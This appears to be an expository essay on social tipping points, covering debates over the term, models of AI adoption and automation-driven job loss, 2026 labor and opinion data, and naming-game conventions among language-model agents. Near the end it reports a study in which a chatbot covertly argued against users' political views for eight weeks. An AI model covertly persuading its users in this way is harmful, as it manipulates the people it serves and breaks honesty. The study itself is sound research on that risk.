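Smith, Christie and Willis objected in *Letter in response to Otto et al (2020)* that all the proposed interventions require radical government action. In their view, civil society usually starts deliberate social change and governments act near the end. Politicians feel bold enough to form their own coalitions only after a broad coalition has reached a critical mass. Treating a subsidy reform as the starting point therefore leaves out the process that makes the reform politically possible.

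They also objected to the comparison with epidemics. One contact can be enough to pass on a disease, but people often adopt a demanding behavior only after several people they know have done so. Researchers call this complex contagion, and it spreads more easily through clusters of close ties. The same number of early adopters may therefore spread a behavior further if they live in one community than if they are scattered across a country.

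Otto, Donges and colleagues, in *Reply to Smith et al* (2020), accepted most of this. They welcomed the suggestion about complex contagion but wanted more data. They denied that their interventions were only for governments, and said that investors, homeowners, business managers and educators could also start them. The divestment movement began as a student campaign, which supports their point.

The reply also raised the problem of conflicting interests. In most European countries, more than 90% of survey respondents thought the climate was changing, and more than 70% expected bad effects. Yet Otto and colleagues judged that national governments had been largely ineffective, and noted that lobby groups and short election cycles often hold politicians back. These majorities far exceed the 25% that changed a convention in the naming game, but people who agree with a survey question may not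 keep to a new behavior that requires sacrifice. Unlike the players in that game, fossil-fuel companies and their investors stand to lose money if decarbonization succeeds.

### The dispute over the term

Some researchers doubt that "tipping point" is a useful name for these processes. In *Defining tipping points for social-ecological systems scholarship*, Milkoreit, Hodbod and colleagues (2018) examined 71 papers from several disciplines and found 23 distinct features in their definitions. They asked whether a lake and a political institution tip by similar mechanisms or the resemblance is only a metaphor. Otto's team still adopted the review's proposed definition, in which a small change "inevitably" triggers a much larger one.

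In 2023, Manjana Milkoreit published *Social tipping points everywhere?*, an article on the risks of overusing the term. *Criticality and critical agency in societal tipping processes towards sustainability* (Smith, Folke and colleagues, 2026) cites it for the warning that it is risky to assume a targeted intervention in a society will have the intended result. Milkoreit, Otto and the climate scientist Timothy Lenton are among the 2026 paper's co-authors.

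The paper concedes that it is difficult to identify a single control parameter or threshold for a society, although the first criterion of 2020 required both. It adds that societies often do not settle into a new stable state. It proposes studying "criticality", the likelihood that a society will tip, and how people can raise or lower it. On this view, preparing the conditions for change deserves as much attention as finding a trigger. This fits the slow history of abolition better than a search for one small push does, but it loses much of the precision that made the original proposal attractive. Researchers would also need to estimate criticality before a change occurs, because anyone can call a society critical after it has tipped.

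In *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) rejected the wider framework. They doubted that one concept could provide much insight into both ocean currents and clean-energy prices. They argued that social changes that look abrupt often have causes going back decades, and that whether such changes are irreversible can be known only in hindsight. They also asked who decides which tipping points are "positive". In 2023, the head of the oil exporters' organization OPEC warned that pressure against fossil fuels might reach a tipping point with irreversible consequences, an outcome campaigners could hope for.

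Kopp and colleagues suggested that researchers who study beneficial social change consider the term "leverage points", which describes opportunities for small actions to have larger effects but doesn't imply a fixed threshold. They accepted that research on rapid shifts, including in the adoption of electric cars, could be valuable. Their claim that the tipping-point framing weakens climate action is less well supported. They presented parts of it as hypotheses to test, and in one experiment they cited, reading about tipping points rather than gradual change did not significantly affect how controllable people thought climate change was.

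Lenton told the environmental news site Grist by email that tipping points are "real and are well established in both climate and social systems". He said the critics had misrepresented efforts to clarify the term and that, in his experience, the framing had helped people understand climate risks. For social systems, the evidence from laboratory groups is stronger than the evidence from real neighborhoods.

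Abrams and colleagues, including Lenton, answered in more detail in 2026, agreeing that a single fixed threshold oversimplifies most transitions. They rated threshold behavior as weaker in social systems than in climate or ecological ones because people can anticipate a threshold and move it. In their account, the tipping point for electric cars depends on six factors: the price difference from gasoline cars, charging stations, battery range, social influence, policy incentives and gasoline prices. High gasoline prices and strong incentives might trigger rapid adoption even where charging stations are scarce.

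Treating price as one of six factors is more realistic than using a single price threshold, but harder to test. If sales fail to take off at a predicted price, any of the other five factors could explain the failure, unless researchers have specified beforehand which combinations should be enough for sales to take off.

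## AI adoption, jobs and public opinion, 2025 and 2026

The spread of AI through business is as hard to interpret as the spread of electric cars. Use of a successful technology usually grows slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. This S-shaped curve can appear even if adopters don't influence one another.

### S-curves and cascades

Suppose each firm decides independently whether to buy an AI service, and buys once the price falls to what the service is worth to it. Those values follow a bell curve with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $20, while the price starts at $150 and falls by $10 a year. Most firms value the service at around $100, so the yearly price cuts bring in a few buyers at first, then many, then a few again. At a price of *p*, the share of firms that have bought is

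share = Φ((100 − p)/20)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

If price plays no part and the service spreads only through contact between users and nonusers, the share of firms using it, *x*, grows at a rate of 0.85 · x(1 − x) a year.

| Year | Price | Users, independent decisions | Users, spread by contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $140 | 2% | 3% |
| 2 | $130 | 7% | 7% |
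| 3 | $120 | 16% | 15% |
| 4 | $110 | 31% | 30% |
| 5 | $100 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | $90 | 69% | 70% |
| 7 | $80 | 84% | 85% |

The two curves never differ by more than about one percentage point, so researchers could not distinguish them with a survey. A threshold cascade can produce a similar curve, as in Granovetter's crowd whose thresholds have a standard deviation of 13. If some early adopters had stayed out, the independent firms would still have bought, spread by contact would only have been slower, and a cascade might never have started.

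According to Cabral's *Equilibrium, epidemic and catastrophe*, the economist Paul David developed a model in 1969 in which differences among adopters produce an S-curve. To show that AI adoption involves more than such differences, researchers need to measure how one firm's adoption affects its rivals.

*From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a review of research on AI use, describes a 2024 study of text from more than 1.1 million websites in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, which found that AI spread like an epidemic through firms' locations and networks. But similar adoption times among connected firms are not enough to show that the firms influenced each other, because neighboring firms may also share customers, suppliers and a labor market, and so have the same reasons to adopt.

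### How firms respond to their rivals

Experiments can avoid this problem by changing what firms believe about one another. *Innovation without Borders?* (Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) used a survey of 3,316 firms in 12 European Union countries. Executives first guessed what share of similar firms had invested in AI, and their guesses for their own country were on average 14 percentage points too low. A random half of the executives then learned the measured shares for their own country and for Germany, France and Italy.

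The informed firms planned to devote 10.1% of their investment over the next 12 months to AI, compared with 8.3% for the others. The team estimated that a firm raises the AI share of its planned investment by 0.57 percentage points for each percentage point increase in the share of domestic peers it expects to invest in AI. Expectations about foreign firms had no significant effect. Firms may fear falling behind domestic competitors, or take their rivals' investment as a sign that AI is worth the money.

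This is good evidence that firms influence one another's plans, but it does not show whether the influence is strong enough for tipping. The feedback test of Abrams and colleagues requires one unit of change to produce at least one more unit of the same kind. This experiment measures how the expected share of rivals that invest in AI at all affects the share of its own budget that a firm plans to spend on AI. In proportional terms, a 1% rise in the first share raises the second by 1.6%, but in percentage points the response is below 1. Neither figure is the one the test requires, because the two shares measure different things.

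*The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on plans to adopt AI and robotics at about 3,000 Italian firms. A one-percentage-point increase in the share of competitors expected to adopt advanced technologies raised a firm's probability of planning to adopt robotics by 0.704 percentage points. The experiment found no significant effect for AI, but it could not rule out a modest one.

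If firms carried out these plans and their rivals noticed, 100 extra robotics adopters would lead to about 70 more, those to about 50 more, and so on, for a total of about 340. The amplification is substantial, but the process stops because each round is smaller than the last. The figure is an average, and the response could be stronger at some levels of adoption than at others. For AI, the two experiments don't establish how strong the influence is or whether it extends from plans to purchases.

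### Business and workplace use

The latest figures on AI use do not show a jump. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg 2026, in Fortune) reports Census Bureau data showing that 25.0% of US business establishments use AI, up 0.4 percentage points. Adoption is 2.3 points higher than firms had predicted six months earlier, but growth can exceed predictions without a cascade. The bureau also broadened its question in November 2025 to cover AI use in any business function, so comparing figures from before and after that date could show a jump where none occurred.

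AI use varies widely between industries. More than 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI, while growth in use has slowed among businesses with fewer than ten employees. A national average could hide a cascade within one industry, but the differences could also exist because AI is more useful to software companies than to small shops.

Gallup (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, found that in the third quarter, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. McKinsey (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, reported that the share of companies seeing any effect of AI on operating profit remained at 37%.

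How far AI adoption has moved along an S-curve also depends on what counts as use. In Baumann and colleagues' sample, 70% of firms used AI at least somewhat, but only 9% used it significantly. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that 69% of firms used AI, though executives averaged only 1.5 hours of use a week.

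### Models of automation

The usual argument for a cascade of job losses is that an employer who automates lowers its costs, which forces its rivals to follow. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, built a model of competition in which each of N identical firms chooses what share of its tasks to automate. Automating a task saves the firm *s*. The worker who loses the job then spends less, which costs the industry ℓ in sales, but the firm itself bears only ℓ/N of that loss. Each further task is also harder to automate, at a rate set by *k*. The most profitable share for a firm to automate is

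a = (s − ℓ/N)/k

while (s − ℓ)/k would maximize the profits of all the firms together. With seven firms and the paper's illustrative values (s = 0.7, ℓ = 0.35 and k = 1, with the wage set at 1), each firm automates 65% of its tasks, although all of them would earn more at 35%.

The formula does not include the rivals' choices, so 65% is a firm's best choice whatever they do, although the firm loses sales when they automate. The model therefore describes a harmful race without a tipping point. Job losses could still be sudden. If every task is equally easy to automate, all firms automate everything as soon as *s* exceeds ℓ/N, which could happen after a small fall in the price of AI.

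Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, also found abrupt changes in a model of a single organization, which replaces workers once AI becomes cheaper after allowing for its risks. They add a possible feedback in which, as more organizations use the same AI system, each can pay a smaller share of its training cost, making the system cheaper for the next user.

Automation itself can tip only if a firm's best choice depends on how many others have automated. Banerjee and Wang (2026) built a model with this property in *The Reverse Big Push*. Local service firms in the model either keep a full team that works with AI or use AI to replace part of the team. A full team earns more from each dollar of demand, but the firm must pay the whole team even when business is slow. Wages also support demand, because workers spend part of them at other local firms.

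In the central example, with wages held fixed, the local market is worth $261 for every $100 of payroll when all firms keep their teams. A firm with a full team earns 15 cents more per dollar of market than an automated firm, or $39.15, while automation would save $37.50 in wages, so firms keep their teams. If every firm automated, local spending would fall by about $23. A full team would then earn only $35.72 more, less than the $37.50 in extra wages, so no firm would rebuild one. The tipping point comes when 48% of firms have automated, beyond which the market is too small to support the remaining teams.

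Firms that look ahead may automate before this point if they expect others to. But keeping teams and automating are both stable outcomes only if automation replaces between 35.9% and 39.2% of a team. Below that range firms keep their teams, and above it they automate regardless of what others do. Stronger feedback widens the range to about eight percentage points in one scenario, while falling wages or quick reemployment nearby narrow it. Banerjee and Wang chose these values for illustration, so the model shows that automation could tip under fairly narrow conditions, not that any real economy meets them.

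The two kinds of model imply different policies. In Banerjee and Wang's model, a temporary subsidy for keeping teams can bring the economy back past the tipping point, and firms then keep their teams without the subsidy. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, a tax on automation has to stay in place as long as nothing replaces the spending lost when workers are displaced.

### Employment in 2026

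Announced layoffs do not show a growing cascade. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 job cuts in May 2026, about 40% of that month's total, but for only 1,265 in October, the lowest figure of the year. Lichtenberg reports these counts from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, and Goldman Sachs's total of 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI since May 2023. Such counts rely on employers' stated reasons and exclude hiring freezes and jobs left unfilled.

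Surveys of firms also find few job losses so far. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 66% of firms used AI to assist with tasks, while only 2% reported employment reductions. In *Firm Data on AI*, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment over three years. According to a summary by the Technology Policy Institute (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found little evidence that job postings for occupations exposed to AI had fallen since late 2022.

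Other data suggest that some groups have already lost work. Goldman Sachs found weaker payroll growth and higher unemployment in the parts of the economy that use AI most, and estimated in June that affected industries were losing a net 11,000 jobs a month to AI. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) cites an August Stanford study that put employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations about 19% below a comparison level. Averages across all firms can hide such losses, especially if employers cut hiring rather than existing staff. But even a large loss among young workers could come from many employers making the same decision independently.

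Larger losses could also arrive suddenly without a cascade. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reported that Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs found companies have historically delayed automation layoffs until downturns. Thousands of firms might therefore cut jobs at once in a recession, each responding to the downturn rather than to other firms, as Weber's pedestrians all open their umbrellas when it starts to rain. To show that losses were self-reinforcing, researchers would need evidence that layoffs at some firms caused otherwise similar firms to automate, and that this continued after the recession ended.

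### Private and public opinion

The economist Timur Kuran explained how public opinion can change suddenly when private opinion has not. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), a study of the East European revolutions of 1989, he described preference falsification, in which people misrepresent their views to avoid the consequences of being honest. He used thresholds to explain when people stop hiding their views.

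Suppose 70 of a company's 100 employees privately oppose a policy, but only five say so publicly. The other 65 have thresholds of 6, 7, 8, up to 70. If the company hires one outspoken critic, six people oppose the policy openly, which starts a cascade like the one in Granovetter's crowd that continues until all the opponents have spoken up. An anonymous poll would have found about 70 opponents both before and after. Comparing anonymous polls with public statements is therefore one way to look for preference falsification.

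The clearest jump in American opinion about AI came between December 2022 and August 2023, when the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% to 52% in Pew Research Center surveys. The share was 50% in June 2025. The rise followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Since people across the country heard about ChatGPT at around the same time, they could have become worried without influencing one another.

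More recent polls also show widespread concern. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026), published in October, reported that 64% of US adults held that view, while 8% thought development was too slow. In November, Our World in Data compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in each. In one of them, a Quinnipiac poll from September, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. These polls asked different questions, so differences between their figures do not show a trend.

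So many people already tell pollsters they are worried about AI that a cascade would reveal less hidden concern among the general public. Employees of AI companies have more reason to keep quiet. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to the risk surged. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit.

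Kuran's account would predict this sequence if each statement made the next one easier to make. But the three men may have been responding separately to the same developments in AI. Evidence for a cascade would need to show that people already held these views, had kept quiet about them, and spoke because others had spoken. Greater attention to these views also does not mean that more people agree with them.

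AI systems can also change private opinion directly. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 people. One chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single conversation with an openly persuasive chatbot. Covert persuasion of this kind looks like a weak way to start a cascade. Open persuasion had a large effect on individuals, but they would have to influence others for a cascade to follow.

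### Conventions among language models

AI agents can form conventions when they interact. Researchers can study these conventions in more detail than human ones, because they can run the same group many times and change one condition at a time. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had copies of a language model play a naming game similar to the human one. In each interaction, two of 24 agents chose a letter from a list, earning 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they did not. Each agent could see its last five interactions but was not told that it belonged to a larger group. The researchers tested four models, and groups of each came to agree on one letter.

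The team then started groups in full agreement on one of two letters and added committed agents that always chose the other. The critical mass ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and which letter was already in use. The lowest figure came from groups of 48, where 2% is a single agent. Groups running one model abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

These differences arose although the agents had no clear preference at the start. With no history, one model, Llama 3.1, chose Q 49% of the time and M 51%. But an agent that had played M and then Q, and had failed to match both times, chose M next 85% of the time. An agent that had played Q and then M, and had also failed both times, chose Q next only 45% of the time. Repeated interactions turned this small asymmetry into a strong group preference.

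Critics objected that the models might be reproducing patterns from their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) points to the group preferences that arose among initially unbiased agents. These are harder to explain as copying from published naming games, because the standard theory gives equivalent names an equal chance. Still, the results describe how particular models respond to particular instructions and cannot replace experiments on people.

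Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, measured critical mass for every pairing of eight emotion words, which they numbered I to VIII. They used four other language models and calculated the thresholds for large populations, after checking the method against simulations. In smaller groups, the critical mass could vary considerably from run to run. The results for one population, running a DeepSeek model, include these:

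| Established word | Competing word | Critical mass |
|---|---|---|
| VI | V | 3% |
| V | VI | More than 63% |
| V | I | 21% |
| I | V | 29% |
| VIII | II | None needed |
| II | VIII | No committed share was enough |

A committed minority of 3% was enough to replace word VI with word V, but replacing V with VI took a majority. Replacing V with word I was much easier. The critical mass needed to overturn a convention therefore depends on the alternative, even within one population. The memory model of the human naming game is consistent with this, since its critical mass changes with how much players value each name.
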